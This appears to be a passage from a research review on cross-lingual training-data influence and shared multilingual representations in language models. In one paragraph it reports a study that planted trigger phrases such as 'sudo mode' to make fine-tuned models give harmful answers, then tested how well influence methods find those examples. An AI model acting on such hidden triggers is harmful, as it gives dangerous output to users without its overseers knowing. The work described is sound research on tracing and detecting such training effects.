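English and Korean differ most obviously at the end of the model, where it has to choose between different tokens. This choice depends on the readout matrix, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the last activation, and the final step turns the scores into probabilities. Ren and colleagues separate the influence a training document has through changes to the readout matrix from the influence it has through changes to the rest of the model.

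They start from what they call the token force, $g$, which lists how each token's score should change to make the correct next token more probable. Its entry for the correct token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. For every other token, it is minus that token's probability. Let $u$ be a token the model trains on, $o$ a token whose prediction is of interest, $h_\ell$ the activation entering layer $\ell$ (with $h_L$ the last one), $R$ the readout matrix and $\eta$ the size of the training step. Apart from a small term for tokens that the two contexts share, the change in the log-probability of $o$ is approximately

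$$\eta\,(g_o\cdot g_u)(h_{L,o}\cdot h_{L,u})\;+\;\eta\,(R^{\top}g_o)\cdot(R^{\top}g_u)\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}h_{\ell,o}\cdot h_{\ell,u}.$$

The first term, the direct channel, comes from changing the readout matrix. It is nonzero only if the two predictions involve some of the same tokens. For example, $g_o\cdot g_u$ is zero if the English page requires a higher score for "dense", the Korean answer requires a higher score for 밀도, and the model's other candidates are all English in the first case and all Korean in the second.

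The second term, the diffuse channel, comes from changing the earlier layers. The readout matrix converts each force into a direction in the space of activations, and different tokens can have similar directions. Suppose the matrix's rows for "dense" and 밀도 have a length of 1 and an inner product of 0.3, and each force has an entry of 0.5 for its own token. Considering only these two tokens, the inner product of the forces is 0 before conversion and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 after it. The English page can therefore influence the Korean answer even if their output tokens don't overlap.

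Both terms have the form derived above, with one factor for activations and one for error signals. But to reduce the computation needed for the second term, Ren and colleagues treat each layer as linear and assume that the error signal reaches every layer unchanged by the layers above it. This leaves out any influence that depends on later layers turning a shared concept into an English word in one context and a Korean word in another. If most cross-lingual influence works this way, the diffuse channel could miss much of it.

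To test whether the second, diffuse channel adds anything across languages, the researchers used 50 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 40 multiple-choice biology and medicine questions from MMLU. They translated each from English into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. For each English item, a method ranked all the translated items from the same set, and its accuracy was the share of its top four that were translations of that item. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, adding the diffuse channel raised accuracy from 0.488 to 0.625 on the MMLU questions and from 0.445 to 0.600 on the GSM8K problems.

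| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Final-layer activations only | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.475 | 0.370 |
| LESS | 0.469 | 0.140 | 0.319 | 0.355 |
| DataInf | 0.419 | 0.070 | 0.313 | 0.175 |
| HyperINF | 0.694 | 0.370 | 0.606 | 0.645 |
| Direct channel | 0.488 | 0.445 | 0.506 | 0.830 |
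| Both channels | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.930 |

LESS, DataInf and HyperINF all use gradients. LESS compares the gradients of a small set of added parameters, while the other two approximate the influence function, simplifying the curvature in different ways. HyperINF scored higher on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B than both channels together (0.694 against 0.625), but much lower on GSM8K. The two channels together did better in the other three columns, though only narrowly on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B. Activations alone did poorly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which again suggests that the error signals matter.

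The direct channel did surprisingly well for a method that depends on shared output tokens, reaching 0.830 on its own on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B. Ren and colleagues checked that the model predicts mostly different tokens for an English item and its translations, with an average overlap below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a mathematics problem usually keeps its numbers in translation, and a few distinctive numerals may be enough to identify it among 50, which could explain the high score. Changing the numbers in the translations would show how much the score depends on them.

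The benefit of the diffuse channel also varied in a related test, in which a method had to find one translated solution to the English problem the model was working on. Adding the channel raised accuracy from 0.861 to 1.000 on Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it from 0.484 to 0.468 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, possibly because the approximation often gets the sign of an influence wrong in a model that has not yet trained on similar data, even when it gets the size about right. About 100 training steps largely corrected the sign errors.

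These tests show that an influence-like score can match texts across languages when few output tokens are shared. They can't show why, because the correct answers were always translations. A model could find translations whether it had only learned which words correspond or had a language-independent concept of density.

### Three explanations for the similarity

The influence formula depends on how similar activations and error signals are, not on how they became similar. If two training runs ended with the same parameters and curvature, every document would have the same score in both, even if only one run had included translated pairs. The similarity could have at least three explanations.

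Texts in different languages share some tokens. Korean text contains numerals, formulas and names in Latin letters, and related languages share many more words. A model may represent these tokens similarly in any language simply because they are the same tokens. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, without deliberately adding parallel data, and regularly tested it on translating single words. The model relied on shared tokens early in training. It first learned to translate words that are spelled the same in both languages, and often copied when it should have translated. For example, when asked to translate the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, it wrote *irréparable* ("irreparable"), which begins with the same token.

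The model did not correctly translate words that shared no tokens with their translations until after about 11 billion tokens of training. Shared tokens therefore cannot explain everything such a model does across languages, although they may have helped it find the other correspondences. They could also explain more of the influence in small or briefly trained models than in large ones.

Translated pairs in the training data could have taught the model to represent the Korean word 얼음 and "ice" similarly in its middle layers and to produce the right word for each language in its later layers. English pages about ice would then have activations and error signals similar to those of Korean text about ice, and a page needs both similarities to influence the Korean predictions.

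A document in one language may change predictions in another because the model has formed a single concept that it uses in every language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that text in different languages leads to similar concepts. The researchers compared models that had each been trained on a single language, and scored from 0 to 1 how consistently sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in another. The average over 36 pairs of languages was 0.78 when the sentences were translations of each other and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled them.

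This does not yet explain influence, because the models' representations matched only after a rotation, which the researchers had to work out from translated sentences. Suppose part of a model represents "ice" as (1, 0) and "bread" as (0, 1), while the Korean 얼음 ("ice") is (0, 1) and 빵 ("bread") is (−1, 0). The two words are equally far apart in both languages, so the geometry is identical. But the inner product of "ice" and 얼음 is 0, while that of "bread" and 얼음 is 1. Judging by these activations alone, an English page about bread would be more likely to influence the Korean answer about ice than an English page about ice. Something has to align the two languages, which could be shared tokens, translated text or the pressure to save parameters in a model that learns both.

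The explanations make different predictions about four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | Leftover shared tokens | Translation alignment | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without parallel data | Influence changes little | Influence falls sharply | Much of the influence remains |
| Compare computation between languages | Languages share little beyond the handling of names and numbers | Languages share word meanings, but not necessarily the steps that use them | Languages share the intermediate steps as well |
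| Score related documents that are not translations | Only those with the same names or numerals are influential | Those with translations of the query's words are influential | Those about the same principle are influential, even in different words |
| Teach a behaviour in one language and test it in another | Mainly answers such as names and dates carry over | Behaviour carries over best between languages with much parallel data | Behaviour also carries over between languages with little parallel data |

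The third experiment could distinguish translation alignment from abstraction with one example. An English page on why solid wax sinks in melted wax involves the same principle as the Korean answer about ice, but doesn't have to mention ice or water. If the model had only learned to match words across languages, the page should have little influence on the Korean answer. If it uses one concept of density for both languages, the page should have some influence, provided that it also influences an English answer about ice. Without the English comparison, a low score might only mean that the model doesn't connect wax with ice in any language.

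Shared computation needs more careful interpretation, because translation alignment can also cause some of it. Once 얼음 has nearly the same activation as "ice", the later layers will process the two in much the same way. Shared steps that translated pairs do little to encourage would be a stronger sign of abstraction. One example is comparing two densities, which the model needs to do to work out whether something floats but not to match the words of a translated pair.

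The translation alignment and abstraction explanations can both be true. A model might form its concept of density mostly from English text, which is plentiful in its training data, and use a few translated sentences to connect Korean words to that concept. Removing this parallel data would then reduce the influence of English pages on Korean answers even if the pages contribute abstract knowledge, so a drop in influence would not rule out abstraction. A more informative test would be whether English documents about subjects absent from the parallel data still influence Korean answers.

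## Do influence scores identify the documents that caused an output?

Such a test depends on influence scores identifying the documents that shaped an answer. Retraining experiments in English suggest that they do this fairly well for large groups of documents but much less reliably for single documents. No one appears to have run the same experiments across languages.

### A local estimate

Influence scores approximate a small adjustment to the finished model, not retraining without a document. Grosse and colleagues define the adjustment with the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

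$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished model's parameters, $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on training passage $i$ have moved from that model's, $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on $z_m$, the page about ice, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the parameters. The first and last terms keep the model close to the finished one, whereas retraining without the page would start from random parameters and could diverge from the original training run at the first step.

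The difference matters for languages because a shared concept space would form during training. Suppose a few thousand translated sentences led the model to represent 얼음 and "ice" similarly early on. Later text might maintain this connection, so the translated sentences could have scores near zero in the finished model, while English pages whose influence on a Korean answer depends on the connection could score highly. But without the translated sentences, those pages might never have influenced the answer. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss such reorganisations, as well as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together.

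"Retraining without the page" can also mean different things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that text seen late in training has more effect, so reshuffling the data and retraining does not measure how each example affected one particular run. Random differences between runs can also hide the effect of a single page. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) avoids this by comparing two runs that are bit-for-bit identical until one receives a different 194-token passage, but this requires a full training run for every passage tested. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which is to measure how the data affect the distribution of outputs over many runs. This suits the question about languages better, since a result that held for only one random seed would reveal little about how models learn.

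Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the local target by directly optimising the objective above for 500 training examples. In the 810-million-parameter model, the scores agreed with the target better than a plain product of gradients did, and about as well as a much slower standard method. This supports the calculation but doesn't show whether the local target captures what happened during training.

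### A test with known causes

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set up cases in which they knew which training sentences should matter. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another only on the sentences without that property. If the first model got a test item right and the second got it wrong, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, so a good influence method should rank them near the top. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English.

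Removing the sentences worked well for most of the grammar. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was too common. Accuracy on facts fell by only 3.7 points in the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points in one trained on Wikipedia. The influence tests used only the facts that the models lost, which were 52 for the first model and 261 for the second.

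The three influence methods treat curvature differently. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final re-estimation. For each test item, the researchers ranked about five million sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on a wrong one. This subtraction cancels much of what the two versions have in common. They also tried BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. For the largest models, the table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

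| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative context | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
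| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% | lower |

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, since any sentence containing "himself" counts as a success.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related to the property. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn to expect "himself" after "the boy hurt". For words like "anymore", the top ten included some sentences with a negation but no such word, and others with such a word but no negation.

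For facts, the related sentences were often less informative. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other top-ranked sentences stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of Germany.

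If the same thing happens across languages, an English page about ice hockey could score highly on the Korean answer about floating ice. The model would only need to connect 얼음 with "ice", as translation alignment predicts. High scores for English pages are therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge unless someone checks what the pages contain.

Comparing a right answer with a wrong one would help. The Korean and Turkish test scored only the completion. Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking documents this way worked about as well as making the comparison for facts and two of the grammatical properties, but was inadequate for reflexives and words like "anymore". In the ice example, one could take a page's influence on 얼음은 물보다 밀도가 낮다 ("ice is less dense than water") and subtract its influence on the same sentence with 높다 ("denser"). A page about ice hockey should affect both sentences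 about equally, so the two influences would mostly cancel.

### Wording, theme and model size

In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues emphasise that influence shifts from shared wording to shared themes as models grow, and they count influence across languages as part of that shift. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, cite the study as evidence that surface features drive influence scores more than meaning does. This fairly describes the study's smallest model, and the strong effect of word order gives it some support in larger models too.

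The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge the trend towards abstraction in discussing their study's limits. Their GPT-2 small and medium models have fewer parameters than the smallest model in the 2023 study, and shared wording should matter most at such small sizes. Even so, the share of top-ranked sentences with a reflexive was higher in models trained on less text, and related constructions became more common with more training. A low recovery rate could therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model learned from a wider range of sentences.

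### Failures in fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They then tested whether the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind, comparing three gradient-based methods with RepSim, which ranks examples by how similar their activations are to the query's.

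In the first task, the model had learned to give harmful answers from 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. When half the examples were harmful, the gradient methods picked a harmful one at least 92.5% of the time with Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random, while RepSim did so 97.7% of the time. The second task was to find examples of the same class as the query. With Llama 2, the gradient methods were right 98% to 99% of the time for types of arithmetic problem, but only 27% to 33% of the time for emotions, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. In the third task, the researchers planted phrases such as "sudo mode" that triggered harmful answers. With five different triggers, the gradient methods found an example with the right trigger at most 43% of the time, compared with 100% for RepSim.

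The first of three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures is that curvature estimates are poor at this scale. These methods add a constant to every curvature, so if most true curvatures are near zero, the constant dominates and the curvature correction has almost no effect. The second is that fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum, and the accuracy of the scores varied during training.

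Their third and most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it gave harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them just as far but raised the rate of harmful answers by about 91 percentage points. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if they had moved at right angles to each other ($0.13\times\sqrt{2}\approx0.18$). The measurements are therefore compatible with a formula that multiplies the movement by the query's gradient.

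The study did not test EK-FAC. Its expected answers were also partly assumptions, since the model may have learned more from other examples than from those of the same emotion. However, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections gave better results for emotions and grammar. RepSim would still be a poor replacement in the study of languages, because an English page and a Korean question can have similar activations even if the page did not influence the answer.

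Different methods also identify different documents as influential. Schoenegger and Roth compared four families of methods, based on activations, gradients, separate text-embedding models and shared words. When they used one method to predict which of two documents another would rank higher, accuracy consistently reached 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and text embeddings. An estimate of how much English contributes to Korean output could therefore depend heavily on the choice of method. The comparison cannot show which family is right, because it measures agreement without removing any documents.

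### Groups of documents

One objection to these results is that they shouldn't be judged by the single most influential document. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries and found none above 1, far too little to account for a whole completion. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. If thousands of passages each contribute a little, removing one will hardly matter, and errors in individual scores may partly cancel when the passages are considered together.

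*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides the best support for this view. It ranked English sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, it set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the models from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. The median difference was about 12 points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points.

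The removed sentences shared few more words with the test items than the random ones did, but they had relevant grammatical structure 4.7 times as often at the median. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage. Influence scores therefore identified useful sentences that a search for shared words would miss, as they would need to do across languages.

The researchers point out that this does not show that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall. The models had only 67 million parameters, and the largest falls were mostly for phenomena the models had barely learned. Adding up individual scores can also underestimate the effect of a group of documents. If 1,000 pages explain why ice floats, removing any one may change nothing, but removing them all may leave the model unable to answer.

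### Scoring a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to solve a different problem, which is that a query contains much more than the behaviour of interest. In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence scores picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers instead set $f$ in the influence formula to the strength of a concept inside the model,

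$$f(\theta)=v\cdot a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$ and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, here "evil". The top-scoring data then concerned subjects such as crime, slavery and conspiracy theories.

The researchers tested the scores by fine-tuning a model on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, removing the top-ranked examples, and fine-tuning again. The model's "evil" rating fell more when the examples were chosen by concept-based influence than by ordinary influence. In a test on real conversations, the advantage was less clear, and a simple activation filter worked best overall. The two kinds of influence score were only moderately correlated on three of the four constructed datasets, at 0.37 to 0.45.

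In the ice example, $x$ would be the Korean question and $v$ a direction for density, which the experimenter could find using English text alone. An English page would score highly if training on it made the density concept more active when the model processed the Korean question. The score would not depend on which Korean words the model outputs, a factor that can hide shared knowledge. But it would ignore every layer after $\ell$, so it could not show that the page made the Korean answer more likely.

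### The missing experiment

The most convincing check would be to remove a topic from the English part of a bilingual corpus, retrain, and see whether Korean answers changed as the scores had predicted. Experimenters would first train a model on English and Korean text, choose perhaps fifty topics, such as why ice floats, and add up the scores of all the English passages about each topic. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, if 1,000 passages had an average score of 0.002, removing them would be predicted to lower the log-probability of the Korean answer by 2, which would reduce its probability to about 14% of the original value.

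They would then retrain from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order. Each run could leave out a random half of the topics, so that every topic was present in some runs and absent from others. If the topics with the largest predicted falls also had the largest actual falls, the scores would be useful even if the predicted sizes were wrong. A large actual fall where the scores predicted almost none would suggest that they did not account for some part of how the model learned, such as the combined effect of many similar pages.

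A small fall would be harder to interpret because the model might have learned the topic from Korean pages, so some runs should remove those as well. The English answers must also get worse, or the removal has failed. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that deleting documents relevant to a fact does not always stop a model from learning it. Other runs should remove the same amount of unrelated English text, since a model trained on less English might get worse at everything.

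Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran something close to the reverse of this experiment. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts, and found that it mostly could not recall those facts in Persian. Deleting only the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact left too much information behind, so they deleted every sentence that named the fact's subject. They did not compare the results with influence scores.

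The experiment may need models of several billion parameters, because English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish in the 810-million-parameter model. The expense of retraining such large models many times would be a serious obstacle. The 270 training runs in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 hours of GPU time, even though the models were very small.

Researchers could also test influence scores without training new models, by using facts that have already been planted in training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts and added documents about them to the training text, controlling how often each fact appeared in each language. They then measured how much seeing a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of how much it helped to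 see the fact in the language of the question. In models with 360 million parameters, this percentage was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. It was 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters, so this effect also seems to grow with model size. Computing influence scores for the planted documents would show whether the scores give similar ratios.

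## Do models represent a concept the same way in every language?

Planted facts should carry over better between languages that a model represents more similarly. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that languages largely share representations of common nouns and of grammatical properties such as the plural, and that these representations tend to lie closest to English. But researchers have found information about the language itself at every depth they have examined, and some popular measures exaggerate how much languages share.

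### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, uses English as an intermediate step even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives *fleur* ("flower"), so the correct next token is 花.

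To see which word the model was heading towards partway through its layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier activation. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the readout matrix's row for token $t$, the lens gives each token a probability

$$P_\ell(t)\propto e^{\,r_t\cdot h_\ell}.$$

In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the probability was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary for the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word ("flower") was more likely than the Chinese one, and the Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, and so did all three models when they had to name the thing a Chinese sentence described.

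English words appeared, though less clearly, even when the model only had to repeat a word in the same language. The model's vocabulary may partly explain this. All the Chinese test words are single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian ones are. The lens can show only single tokens, so an English word may be the best available match for a concept only because the Russian word has no token of its own. In the Chinese repetition task, where every word had its own token, the Chinese word became likely alongside the English one.

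These results have two possible explanations. The model may translate *fleur* into English, work in English, and then translate the result into Chinese. Or its middle layers may represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't specific to any language but is closest to the English word.

An example shows how the second possibility could also produce English words. Suppose the row for "flower" has components of 0.8 along a concept direction and 0.6 along an English direction, while the row for 花 has components of 0.6 along the concept direction and 0.8 along a Chinese one. An activation of length 10 that points purely along the concept direction scores 8 with "flower" and 6 with 花. The lens then makes "flower" $e^2$, or about seven, times as likely as 花, although the activation has no component along the English direction. If later layers add 10 along the Chinese direction, 花 scores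 14 while "flower" still scores 8, so 花 becomes much more likely.

Wendler and colleagues prefer this second reading. They measured how close activations were to the model's tokens in general, on a scale where 100% means as close as the tokens are to one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and rose to only about 30% by the end. Most of each middle-layer activation therefore didn't affect which word the lens displayed, so the activation was unlikely to be just the English word. The lens can't show what else it contained. It could have been a language-free concept, information about the prompt, or something specific to French.

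### The English-centred view

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models determine the main content of a sentence in a representation space shaped by English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages.

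Nouns and verbs generally went through English much more often than articles and prepositions. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but *du* and *le* did not go through English.

These percentages fit either reading, since a concept that lies nearest to English would also show up as an English word. The researchers' second experiment is more informative because it used steering vectors. To steer a model towards love, for example, one can subtract its activation for "hate" from its activation for "love" and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for 72 words from sentences in five languages. They counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the target word and remained coherent.

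English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues reason that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work equally well.

Vectors made from English sentences could have an advantage even if the direction is the same in every language. The dataset has only ten sentences per word in each language, so if a model processes English more reliably, English sentences will give a less noisy estimate of the direction. Making the vectors from more sentences would help to distinguish this from a real difference between languages, since an advantage that came from noise should shrink.

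The same study also contains evidence for shared representations. The researchers mixed a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" with those for the Dutch equivalent, in varying proportions. If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing changes only the language part. The model kept answering correctly, at a rate between its rates for the two languages, and was most likely to answer in English. Together, these results suggest that the fact is largely shared and that English has an advantage when the model selects the words of its answer.

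### Averaging a concept over several languages

The logit lens only reads activations, but Dumas and colleagues changed them with activation patching, as in the earlier example of *seelik* and *moulin*. In one test, they prompted Llama 2 7B to translate *citron*, the French for "lemon", into Chinese, and tried to make it write the Chinese word for "book" instead. They first ran the model on prompts that translate "book" between other pairs of languages, from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the word for "book" across these prompts. They then replaced the activations at the last token of *citron* with these averages, from a chosen layer onwards, and checked which word the model wrote.

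With 200 such pairs of prompts, the model gave a very high probability to "book" in Chinese when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. When it began later, the answer was "lemon", because the concept had already passed from the earlier activations to the end of the prompt. The averages also worked better than activations from a single German-to-Italian prompt.

This improvement is the main evidence against purely language-specific codes. Suppose, as in the earlier middle-layer example, that the concept part of each activation for "book" has a squared length of 4 and the language part has a squared length of 1. If the five language parts are orthogonal, averaging the activations leaves the concept part at 4 and reduces the language part to 0.2, so the concept becomes clearer. If each language instead had its own unrelated code for "book", the average would mix all five codes, each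 at a fifth of its normal strength, and translation should get worse.

The benefit depended on mixing languages, not just on averaging more prompts. When the researchers averaged activations over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, the Chinese word for "book" became no more likely. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, also improved only when the average mixed languages. Given the averaged activations in a prompt that asked for a definition, the model defined the word about as well as when it received the word itself.

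But Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from prompts containing the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. Körner and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of EuroLLM by leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They also used a more varied set of 398 nouns and required the whole word to be correct, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. For most language pairs, the model translated the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally.

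But they also found that some of the apparent gains came from removing ambiguity in the French word rather than from better translation. The French *avocat* means both "avocado" and "attorney". EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado", but the expected answer was "attorney". Averaging over languages with separate words for the two keeps only the intended meaning, so the patched model answered "attorney". Similarly, the model normally copied the French *tour* into English as "tour", but wrote "tower" after patching. The average contained the right concept in both cases. For the rarest words, patching sometimes made translations from French and Spanish less accurate, perhaps because the languages share those concepts less well.

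Averaging also doesn't settle the dispute over whether the shared representation is just the English word. If a model internally translated every word for "book" into English, the five activations would still be similar and their average would still work. Körner and colleagues partially tested this with patches made from prompts that copy English words. For output in Mandarin or Russian, these English patches worked no better than the averages over other languages, and sometimes worse, which counts against the English-word explanation. However, the comparison is biased toward the averages, because they combine up to 42 language pairs while the English patch comes from one.

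### Shared grammar

Most of these experiments concern nouns, which are easy to match across languages. Grammar is a harder test. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for properties such as number, gender and tense across 23 languages. They studied Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

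They found the features with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. For each language and property, the researchers then trained a classifier to detect the property from the middle layer's activations, and listed the 32 features that most affected its decisions. They measured overlap between languages as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared on any of the languages' lists.

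The overlap reached about 50% for some properties, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a training set dominated by English does not seem to prevent shared grammar features.

To check that the classifiers relied on these features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed all those shared by at least two languages. In Llama 3, average accuracy fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. They also changed single features while the model translated text, and could often turn a present-tense sentence into the past tense, or a masculine word into a feminine one, without affecting other properties. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough, and they often had to raise a feature's activity far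 above normal levels.

These results fit with the finding that small grammatical words rarely pass through English. English has no separate word that just marks a noun as plural or feminine, so a feature for either could be active in every language without the logit lens showing an English word. Gender is also hard to explain by word matching alone. The word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so matching the two words would tend to mix the genders rather than produce a feature that tracks them.

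The autoencoders have two limitations. They learned from mostly English text, which may have made them better at finding features that English also uses. They also find only properties that correspond to directions, so they would miss part of any property that the model represents in a more complicated shape.

### Language information at every depth

Classifiers can identify a text's language from a model's middle layers, so those layers contain more than concepts. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, the 2026 study that found separate clusters for three languages in the middle of Llama 3.2 1B, also trained classifiers to distinguish 200 languages. Their average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 using the first layer and at least 0.88 using any later layer.

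This is less surprising than it sounds, because the classifiers used the average activation over all the tokens in a sentence, and the tokens differ between languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* therefore also examines 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). Since the wording fits both languages, any preference for one language must come from the model. The paper compares each sentence's activation with the average activation for each language, calculated from translated European Parliament speeches.

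The researchers conclude that the model increasingly treats the ambiguous sentences as Spanish, but their counts don't clearly support this. In layer 8, the middle of the model, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closest to the Portuguese average. In the last layer, 68% were closest to the French average, though they make no sense in French. So were 97% of the sentences that the researchers had made clearly Portuguese. The averages from parliamentary speeches probably don't suit short sentences from news sites, at least in that layer.

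A related experiment provides better evidence. The researchers put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous one and measured only the ambiguous sentence's activations. These activations generally moved towards the average for the added sentence's language, and moved further in the middle layers than in the first and last. Since the ambiguous sentence had not changed, the model must have carried information about the language over from the context. The researchers acknowledge that the study does not rule out shared concepts in the same layers.

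Models may need only a few features to represent a text's language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features of Llama 3.1 8B that are active in every one of 100 sentences in a language. They discarded any that were also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens, because such features respond to things like punctuation and spacing. This removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five per language.

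When they removed the two strongest of these features from a layer, the model became worse at predicting text in that language but not in the others. The effect was larger in later layers. A classifier could identify the language from even one such feature, even if the representation is mostly shared. But the search would miss features active in only some of a language's sentences. Punglia and colleagues could still identify the language after removing ten directions, which suggests some of the information about language is more widely spread.

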